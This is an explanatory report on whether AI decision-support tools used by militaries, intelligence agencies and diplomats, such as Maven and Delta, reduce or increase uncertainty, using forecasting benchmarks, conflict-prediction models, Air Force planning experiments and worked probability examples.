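# Do AI Decision-Support Tools Reduce or Increase Uncertainty for Governments and Militaries?

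## What are AI decision-support tools, and what would it mean for them to reduce uncertainty?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gather data, assess a situation and propose options, leaving the choice to a person. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, manage supplies and compare courses of action (military planners' term for complete options that specify who does what, when and with which means). Intelligence agencies use them to sort incoming reports and draft assessments. Foreign ministries use them for research and writing, and some also use related tools to look for early signs of armed conflict. All these institutions act on incomplete information, and a common argument for the tools is that they reduce users' uncertainty.

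*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote intricate decision trees and gradually added specialist knowledge to them. Such software follows fixed rules and always returns the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and many now include a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An officer can check a range formula line by line, but it is often hard to trace how a learned model gets from input to output, so users must also estimate how reliable the model is.

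Reducing uncertainty is close to the official purpose of intelligence work. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes for the CIA's in-house research centre under the pen name William Martin says that decision-makers delegate their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service "in order to reduce uncertainty ...". When the service uses an AI tool, it delegates part of that work to software. Whether the decision-maker knows more as a result is an empirical question. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", which presumes that the software helps, but they keep the term because it is widely used.

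### Six functions

The literature has no agreed definition of AI decision-support tools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives a practical one by listing six functions that a military decision-support system performs.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds, connects them and keeps the store up to date | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply records, social media feeds |
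| Generate | Produces information and suggestions fitted to one user's role | For a supply planner, the units likeliest to run short of ammunition and ways to restock them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A screen that a watch officer arranges around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Formatting and sending a fire order once a human has approved it |
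| Share | Opens the store, whole or filtered, to other authorised users | A version for an ally that leaves out restricted material |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | Reading the status of artillery units from the Army's fire-control software |

Only some of these functions change what people know. Ingesting data and generating assessments can change a commander's understanding of the world. Automating orders and connecting older systems mostly save labour, though they also prevent the errors people make when retyping information from one system into another. When headquarters share one store of data, they stop contradicting each other about the facts, but they also share its mistakes.

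Artillery supply involves an ordinary kind of uncertainty. Before planners can send shells to a unit, they need to know how many it has left. US Army units report that figure in status returns which, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, have a reputation for gaps and inaccuracy, and staff then sort out the rest by voice, email and chat. A system that took in stock levels directly and showed them to everyone would reduce this uncertainty, but only if it received the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think writing the software is easier than getting the data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

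Systems that perform these functions differ considerably. Wood and colleagues discuss both a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and text data, and a face-recognition product that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. Evidence that one of these works is not evidence that the other does, and a finding about "AI advice" in general may not apply to a particular system.

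### From raw data to a human decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example in which intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images that reveal hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual troop movements. It then returns a ranked list. For each target, the list gives a confidence level, the sources, and an estimate of the damage a strike would do to civilians and their infrastructure.

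An analyst then picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions and favours combinations that endanger fewer civilians and friendly troops. New intelligence indicates that the target is getting ready to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The revised plan relies on a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby.

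The US military's Maven Smart System works in much the same way in practice. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. Image-recognition models detect possible targets in satellite or drone footage and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a target and compare the forces able to strike it by time, distance and fuel, and a ranking algorithm proposes candidates. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Language models let users ask questions about this information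 in plain English and search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

Each stage can lose some information about uncertainty. An image model typically computes a score, but a box on a screen is either there or not. A ranking puts one option above another without showing how wide the gap is, and it doesn't show whether the software missed a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". That seems right as a description of the sequence, even when every recommendation is sound. Human staffs also narrow the options before a commander sees them, but the commander can ask a staff officer why an option was dropped, whereas a system may not have kept a usable record.

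*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. An autonomous weapon acts only during a mission, whereas a decision-support system can describe, predict or recommend at many points, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage after an attack.

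Errors in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Users of an autonomous weapon therefore need to foresee how it will behave after they activate it, while users of a support system need to tell its good advice from its bad. Some systems can be switched between the two roles. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the machine decides. Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, can also weaken the distinction without any change of mode.

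### Who uses them

Maven is the largest system for which public figures exist. It had a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and NATO allies use it too. Maven has now spread well beyond experimental use in a few headquarters, so any error common to all its screens would reach a very large number of people.

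Ukraine built its own system, Delta, and used it in the defence of Kyiv in 2022. The government later ordered its use at every level of the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* lists its purposes as tracking the battlefield in real time, planning, and sharing information between units and, when needed, with allies. Early in 2026, Delta gained a module that replaced paper reports on drone missions and gives every level of command, from the company to the General Staff, dashboards built from the same records, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Delta's AI component detects enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70% accuracy for unique units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). A commander can't tell from that accuracy figure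 whether the remaining 30% are tanks that the software missed or tractors that it labelled as tanks, and these two kinds of error call for opposite precautions.

Israel's best-known systems are Gospel and Lavender. According to press accounts, Gospel generates targets such as buildings, and Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. Blanchard and Bruun mention another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a given place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that China has experimented with support systems for both strategic and tactical decisions. Secrecy limits what outsiders can know about all of these systems and the American one.

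On the civilian side, the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to a speech by its deputy director, Michael Ellis, covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. Ellis promised that AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them, but would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Key judgements are the part of an assessment that busy readers are most likely to read, so software that drafts them is closer to doing the analysts' thinking than Ellis's promise suggests.

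Diplomats use AI tools mainly for writing and research. The US State Department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees and saves its users about two hours a week, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which paid for the project. The German Federal Foreign Office has gone further towards forecasting. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) describes the ministry's heavy investment in conflict prediction and its data tool PREVIEW, but cautions that warning of a crisis does not in itself prevent one. CCEW's *Symposium Report 2025* records that the ministry co-organised a research meeting on such methods that year. The columnist Karishma Vaswani (2026) writes that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own "second brain" for diplomacy from open-source software.

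### Five things to be uncertain about

"Uncertainty" is too vague to measure unless we specify what the uncertainty is about. Suppose a rival state moves armoured units towards a border, and a government with good AI tools has to respond. It may be unsure about the facts, the rival's intentions, the consequences of its own response, the reliability of its tools, and its own organisation. Reducing one of these uncertainties can leave another unchanged or increase it.

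The factual questions are how many vehicles have moved, what type they are, and where they are now. Each has a true answer when it is asked, and somebody can often check that answer later. Sensors, image recognition and data fusion have their clearest advantage on these questions.

A rival's intentions are harder to observe than its forces. The same column of tanks might belong to an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. The rival has reasons to mislead, and its leaders may not have decided yet, in which case there is no settled intention to discover. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US geospatial intelligence agency, holds that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to CSIS. They might do this by recalling precedents or suggesting interpretations that a tired analyst would miss, but they would still have to rely on outward signs,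 many of which a skilled deceiver controls.

Judging the consequences of a decision means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. If a government reinforces its border and a rival attacks, the reinforcement may have provoked the attack or merely failed to prevent it. Some consequences can be predicted on a solid technical basis, such as the blast radius of a munition against a known type of building. Predictions of how a foreign cabinet will react to the explosion lack a similar basis, even when both appear on the same screen.

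A government can also misjudge its tools. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems tend to fail in tasks or surroundings their designers did not have in mind, that battlefield data are often incomplete or wrong, and that an enemy can tamper with them. A model that did well in an exercise therefore has an unknown error rate in a later crisis.

Finally, institutions often lack information about themselves. US air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how hard it is to keep the versions at different commands consistent. They warn that mismatches can lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. Commanders in that position don't know what their own people know, and can't be sure what those people will do with an order or how soon. Shared software can clearly help with this, though debates about AI and war tend to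 overlook this mundane benefit.

Reducing one kind of uncertainty can increase another. A government that detects tanks it would once have missed knows the tanks are there, but now has to worry about why.

### Odds, accuracy and confidence

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, and his distinction applies to all five. Under risk, the odds are known, as with dice or a large insurer's fire claims, while under uncertainty in his strict sense, nobody has a sound basis for assigning odds. Daily ammunition use in a long campaign is close to risk, because planners have months of records. Whether a particular leader will use nuclear weapons in a crisis with no close precedent is close to uncertainty in this sense. Software will print "70%" whether the figure summarises a long record or expresses a guess.

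The accuracy of a judgement, or how well it fits the world, is different from the confidence of the person making it. A tool might improve accuracy while lowering confidence, for instance by showing officials that they had been too sure, or it might lower accuracy while raising confidence. Someone who claims that AI "reduces uncertainty" could mean that it improves accuracy or that it raises confidence, but only better accuracy is a clear gain.

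Three measures help keep them separate. The first, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a useful forecast. If an event occurs in 2% of weeks, a forecaster who gives it a 2% chance every week is perfectly calibrated but provides no warning of when it is more likely.

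The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling dangerous weeks from quiet ones. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Because the score squares each error, confident mistakes raise it heavily. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

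Entropy comes from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It measures how open a question is, given the probabilities that someone assigns to the answers. For a yes-or-no question,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

in units of bits. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. The outcome appears nowhere in the formula. A person who is certain and wrong has an entropy of zero, the same as a person who is certain and right. Applied to stated beliefs, then, entropy measures confidence, and calibration and the Brier score are needed to test accuracy.

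### A warning tool at work

Suppose a rival is preparing an attack in 2% of weeks. This is the base rate, or how often an event happens before anyone considers evidence about the specific case. A government installs a tool that raises an alarm in 90% of the weeks when the rival is preparing an attack and in 5% of the weeks when it isn't. If the tool raises an alarm this week, how likely is it that the rival is preparing an attack?

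The probability of a real preparation after an alarm is about 27%, though many people answer something near 90%. Out of 1,000 weeks, 20 have a real preparation, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 quiet weeks, which adds 49 false alarms. That makes 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27%, are real.

Before the alarm, the government puts the probability of an attack at 2%. It is nearly sure of peace, and the entropy is only 0.14 bits. The alarm raises the probability to 27% and the entropy to 0.84 bits, so the government becomes six times as uncertain even though the tool worked as designed.

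In the other 933 weeks the tool gives no alarm. A real preparation is under way in only two of them, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 0.2% and the entropy to 0.02 bits. The average entropy, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.067 × 0.84 + 0.933 × 0.02, or about 0.08 bits, a little over half the original figure. Other numbers would not make the average rise, because new evidence can never raise the average entropy of someone who knows its error rates and reasons correctly from them. Someone describing all the weeks can therefore truthfully say that the tool reduces the government's uncertainty, while someone describing only the weeks with an alarm, which are the ones ministers will remember, can truthfully say that the tool increases it.

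How the government interprets the alarm matters as much as the tool itself. Without a tool, a steady forecast of 2% earns a Brier score of 0.020, where lower is better. An official who correctly forecasts 27% after an alarm and 0.2% after silence improves the score to 0.015. A colleague who mistakes the 90% detection rate for the chance of attack, and so forecasts 90% after each alarm, scores 0.042, about twice as bad as having no tool. Yet this colleague feels surer after an alarm than the official does, with an entropy of 0.47 bits compared with 0.84.

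These calculations assume that preparations occur in 2% of weeks, but in practice a government wouldn't know the true rate. The same alarm would imply about an 8% chance of real preparations if they occur in 0.5% of weeks, and about a 49% chance if they occur in 5%. The tool's error rates are no easier to determine. At one real preparation every 50 weeks, a government would need about 19 years to observe 20 of them, and by then the rival, the sensors and the software would all have changed. Because the probabilities themselves can't be reliably known, this is uncertainty in Knight's sense, and the tool should report a range.

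A government would naturally seek a second opinion after an alarm that leaves only a 27% chance of real preparation. Suppose it has another tool with the same error rates, and that a false alarm by one tool in a quiet week, or a miss in a week of preparation, doesn't make the same error by the other more likely. Each tool raises an alarm in 90% of weeks of preparation and 5% of quiet weeks, so each alarm multiplies the odds of preparation by 18. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 18 to 49 after one alarm, and reach 324 to 49 after two, which is a probability of about 87%.

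If the second tool merely repeats the first tool's data, its alarm was bound to follow and adds nothing.

| Evidence | Probability of an attack in preparation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 2% | 0.14 bits |
| One tool, silent | 0.2% | 0.02 bits |
| One tool, alarm | 27% | 0.84 bits |
| Two independent tools, both alarm | 87% | 0.56 bits |
| One tool and a copy, both alarm | 27% | 0.84 bits |

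The last two rows look identical to the minister, who sees two alarms on two screens in each case. A minister who mistakes the copy for an independent source will put the probability at 87% when the evidence supports 27%, and a third screen with the same data would raise that estimate above 99%. This is false confirmation. It results from failing to notice that several reports share one origin, and it can happen even when the tools work correctly and the analysts are careful.

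Even partial overlap between two tools weakens the second alarm more than one might expect. If the second tool copies the first in a random half of weeks and judges independently in the rest, two alarms justify a probability of about 40%. That is much closer to the 27% for a tool that always copies the first than to the 87% for a fully independent one. An independent tool can also disagree with the first, which a copy never does. If it stays silent after the first tool's alarm, the probability drops from 27% to below 4%, and the government can relax somewhat.

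Decision-support systems make this kind of overlap easy to create and hard to spot. One satellite image can pass through an image-recognition model, appear in an analyst's summary, enter a language model's briefing, and come back from an ally who received it through a shared feed. According to Palantir documents quoted by CSIS, Maven's screens share "a live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. This helps units that have to act together, but it also means that when ten headquarters look at Maven and agree, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one headquarters' opinion. Even when the data are separate, two tools built on the same language model can misread different evidence in the same way, and a senior Pentagon official has acknowledged that his department depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems. Before counting a second alarm as confirmation, an analyst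 needs to trace both alarms back to the original observations and to the models that interpreted them.

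## How far do the tools improve warning, forecasting and planning?

Decision-support tools could reduce uncertainty by combining scattered reports, spotting changes in imagery, forecasting events, generating and comparing plans, and giving staff more time for checking. The evidence is much better for some of these benefits than for others. Public tournaments score AI forecasts against what later happens, while most of what outsiders know about military planning software comes from press releases and interviews.

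### Combining reports and watching imagery

US air planners work on a 72-hour cycle. They match each target with a weapon, each weapon with an aircraft, and each aircraft with a crew, refuelling tankers and often escorts. A strike therefore comes three or four days after headquarters issues its guidance, a delay that repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software, which does not exist yet, that would hold all this information in one place and schedule aircraft roughly as delivery companies schedule vans. A plan written three days ahead depends on a three-day forecast of the weather, the enemy's air defences and the target's location. Cutting the cycle to one day would reduce planners' uncertainty even if forecasting did not improve.

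With Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison measures labour, not how many targets each group identified correctly, how many it missed or how many civilians it endangered. Sensors and networks also changed in those 19 years, so Maven alone doesn't explain the reduction in staff. Having fewer people could improve accuracy, because fewer handovers mean fewer copying errors, or reduce it, because fewer people are there to notice mistakes.

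Tools that spot changes in imagery are easier to assess, because a person can usually check the picture. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) treats machine learning as prediction in the statistical sense of "filling in missing information". By that definition, software that labels a blurred shape as a tank is making a prediction about the present.

Suppose analysts watch 1,000 sites, new vehicles have appeared at ten of them, and the analysts have time to study 100 images a day. If they pick images at random, they will find one of the ten on average. If they use software with the same error rates as the warning tool in the earlier example, it will flag 90% of changed sites and 5% of unchanged ones, which is nine real changes and about 50 false ones. The analysts have time to look at all 59, so they find nine changes instead of one. Experienced analysts don't pick at random,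 so the real gain would be smaller. Most of the flags are still false, but an analyst can check each one in a few minutes by looking at the image. A false alarm about a rival's plans is harder for a minister to dismiss, because no image would settle whether it was true.

### AI forecasters against expert people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. It compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from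 the firm Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. Language models have an advantage on these because they can look up a lot of past data. "Market" questions come from public forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, which are closer to what a foreign ministry wants to know. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions.

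Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the human participants answered their questions once, in mid-2024, under time pressure and without working in teams. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the organisers adjust statistically for difficulty. Some models also copied market prices when the prompt included them, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the complaint about the old human baseline after the July announcement. The complaint is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

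A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem, because people and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
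|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By the summer of 2026, the professionals' lead had nearly disappeared, although four of them individually still beat every bot. Only the best systems came close, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he discloses that he works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboards he relies on are public.

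A government that already consults superforecasters would gain little accuracy from software that only equals them, though it could ask the software hundreds of questions a day. A government that relies on officials who never score their own predictions could gain much more. Both would still need someone to turn their worries into questions that can be scored, such as "Will the rival's forces cross the border before 1 June?" rather than "What does the rival want?" In Good Judgment's trials, forecasting questions written by AI models relied on data that did not exist and left unclear what would count as a yes. The firm has a commercial interest in this finding, but writing the questions is part of the work, and the tournaments leave it out.

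### Forecasting wars

Forecasting armed conflict is harder. The best-documented system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It uses machine learning to produce monthly forecasts of deaths in conflicts involving states, up to three years ahead. Its inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate and political institutions. According to PRIO (2025), VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

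Wars often last for years, so the previous year's list would also name many of the right countries. A forecasting model should therefore have to beat a simple rule. VIEWS' organisers built several such rules for a competition they launched in 2023, which drew teams from 13 research institutions. One rule, "Conflictology", takes a place's monthly death counts from the last 12 months and treats each as equally likely for any future month. PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings in February 2025, both for whole countries and for smaller areas.

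More elaborate models have since done better, though often only slightly. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each half a degree of latitude and longitude across, and forecast a full range of possible death tolls for each square and month. Fewer than 0.4% of these square-months have any recorded deaths, so always forecasting zero is nearly always right. They compared models using a score like the Brier score, but for a full range of outcomes, where lower is better. For 2018, their main model scored 0.130, compared with 0.144 for always forecasting zero, an improvement of about 10%. In 2021 and 2022, when death tolls were far higher, the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

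The margins are small partly because of how the score works. When almost every correct answer is zero, good and bad models get similar average scores. A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues indicates that small gaps in the score can reflect sizeable differences in quality. Their model also has a clear advantage when conditions change. When deaths fell by about four-fifths in 2023, Conflictology kept forecasting the earlier level of violence, and its score was more than twice as bad as their model's. Their models later ranked first among the teams' entries for small areas.

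Most of the predictive power comes from knowing where people have recently been fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists the published scores of an earlier version of VIEWS on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks real conflicts above quiet places. A basic model scored 0.049. Adding conflict history raised the score to 0.225, and the complete system, which also uses other information, scored 0.277. Conflict history therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gain over the basic model. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that uses only past patterns of violence and scores higher than the 2020 version of VIEWS on the same measure.

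This helps explain why conflict models are better at predicting where violence will occur than when. Mittermaier and colleagues found the same weakness in their own forecasts, which gave a district of Cameroon near the Nigerian border less than a 1% chance of deaths in a period when many people died there. A map of places at risk can still be very useful to an aid agency deciding where to store food. But a government that fears a sudden attack by a rival it is at peace with needs to know the timing, and there is little recent violence for a model to learn from. PRIO did not include Iran among the ten countries it expected to be the deadliest in 2026.

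Forecasts that give a range are still useful, because a commander or aid official might prepare differently if told that next month will probably bring ten deaths but could bring 1,000. Little is known about whether officials do so. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but that political sensitivities usually prevent its researchers from learning how. One exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into rules for releasing money before a food crisis.

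### Generating and comparing plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Six companies and one in-house team built tools for each of the two later rounds. In DASH 2 the tools had to choose the best available weapon system for a given target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that they answered in under ten seconds and about as accurately as people, after two weeks of development. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

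Major General Robert Claude was more guarded in a speech covered in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He said human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. His remarks are compatible with Henley's account, since human plans contain errors too. But if the error rate stays the same, producing thirty times as many options also produces thirty times as many bad ones. Henley mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 300 options would include 90 bad ones.

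The DASH 3 experiment required fuller plans, for problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best system took less than a minute to produce its courses of action, 97% of which were "viable and tactically valid", while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans met the standard. The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. The official account does not explain the criteria or indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

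The human planners were also at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most were experienced in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human planners often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. Its engineers were therefore responsible for some of that success, and they would need time to do the same work in a real crisis.

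"Best in class" also leaves out the other systems. Suppose seven tools each have a true success rate of 85% and each produces 30 plans. The top scorer will average about 93% through luck alone. The Air Force compared its best machine result with a typical human one, but it would be fairer to compare the average for both or the best for both. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, so the best tool probably did outperform these people on this task, but it is unclear how well a typical tool would have done.

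A plan also counts as viable if forces could carry it out, even though the enemy might still defeat it. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) recommends judging people, data and software together, by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, support sound reasoning under uncertainty and improve decisions through feedback. The headline result of DASH 3 can't be used to judge any of these, because it compares software with people, who are meant to use the software in their own planning. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was more modest about what people might gain from using it, saying that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

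The tools' speed may matter more than the quality of their first drafts, because it gives staff more time to check them. A staff that had 19 minutes and received its options in one minute would have 18 left for checking. That allows nearly two minutes each for ten options but less than four seconds each for 300, which is too short for any check. Staff would do better to ask for a few options that differ in important ways. The benefit is also lost if commanders use the extra time to plan more strikes.

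### Good data, agreed goals and causes

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to explain why better prediction may not make war much less uncertain. When one input to a decision becomes easier to get, the inputs used with it become more valuable. AI makes prediction easier, so good data and clear judgement matter more, and both are often lacking in war. In Georgia Tech's summary of their argument, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself.

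The earlier example of the warning tool shows how prediction differs from judgement, because two ministers can accept the same forecast and disagree about how to act on it. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is preparing an attack is 27%. Suppose both ministers agree that an attack on an unprepared country would cause ten units of harm. One thinks that mobilising needlessly would cause one unit. The expected harm is then 0.27 × 10, or 2.7, from waiting and 0.73 × 1, or 0.73, from mobilising, so this minister wants to mobilise. A colleague believes that needless mobilisation could itself start a war and puts the harm at five units. The expected harm from mobilising is then 0.73 × 5, or 3.65, which is more than the 2.7 from waiting, so the colleague prefers to wait.

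A better forecast could still lead both ministers to the same decision. If a second, independent tool raised the probability to 87%, the expected loss would be 8.7 from waiting and at most 0.65 from mobilising, so both would mobilise. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that prediction can't determine goals, but disagreements about goals affect the decision less as a forecast approaches certainty. They matter most when the probability is in the middle of the range, where most forecasts about a rival's plans are likely to remain.

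Brookings concluded in 2020 that machines might replace people where problems are well defined and relevant data are plentiful. Recent results also cast doubt on the need for plentiful data. Language models now match expert forecasters on many one-off events that lack a long series of past data, because they can search for and weigh written reports much as people do. They still need relevant reports, and a rival planning a surprise attack will try to keep such reports from appearing.

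Planning raises a further difficulty because it requires causal reasoning. Beyond forecasting how likely an attack is, a planner must estimate how much a particular action would change that likelihood. Suppose governments usually reinforce a border when they already expect trouble. In the historical data, reinforcements will then often precede attacks, even if they prevent many others. This pattern can improve a model's forecasts, but a planner who concluded from it that reinforcements cause attacks might leave the border undefended.

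In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026), a US Marine Corps planner in Japan, argues that military campaigns fail because nobody decided which objective mattered most, and seldom for lack of information. He holds that analysis cannot find that priority in the data. He and his colleagues used language models, including Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, to define the role of the US headquarters in Japan. Each framework the models generated was orderly and defensible but distorted some part of the headquarters' work. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) likewise observe that plans still fail on integration and coherence despite better tools and more data.

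Denzel's case is also evidence that the tools can help. Because new frameworks took almost no effort to produce, the planners could generate several and see where each one failed. They concluded that the headquarters had three separate roles that no single scheme could cover, and advised the commander to accept this. The software helped them rule out several simple but wrong answers, although it did not settle what to prioritise.

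In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) make the stronger claim that language models are by design unable to reason about situations without precedent. They infer this from exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, where students had to design a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the language model they consulted, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, mentioned Taiwan. A human instructor noticed the omission. The exercise illustrates that a tool and its users can overlook the same thing. But one exercise with an old model is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's claim, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. De Neufville once had similar doubts about whether language models could produce new insights, but dropped them when the models began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

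### Earlier promises to lift the fog of war

Earlier generations also expected technology to lift the "fog of war", as soldiers call the uncertainty of battle. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, brought management methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon and tried to reduce uncertainty through quantitative analysis. In Vietnam, where holding territory meant little, the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that units inflated their counts to please superiors. Even an honest count would have been a poor guide to the enemy's determination. A later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was a valid measure of success.

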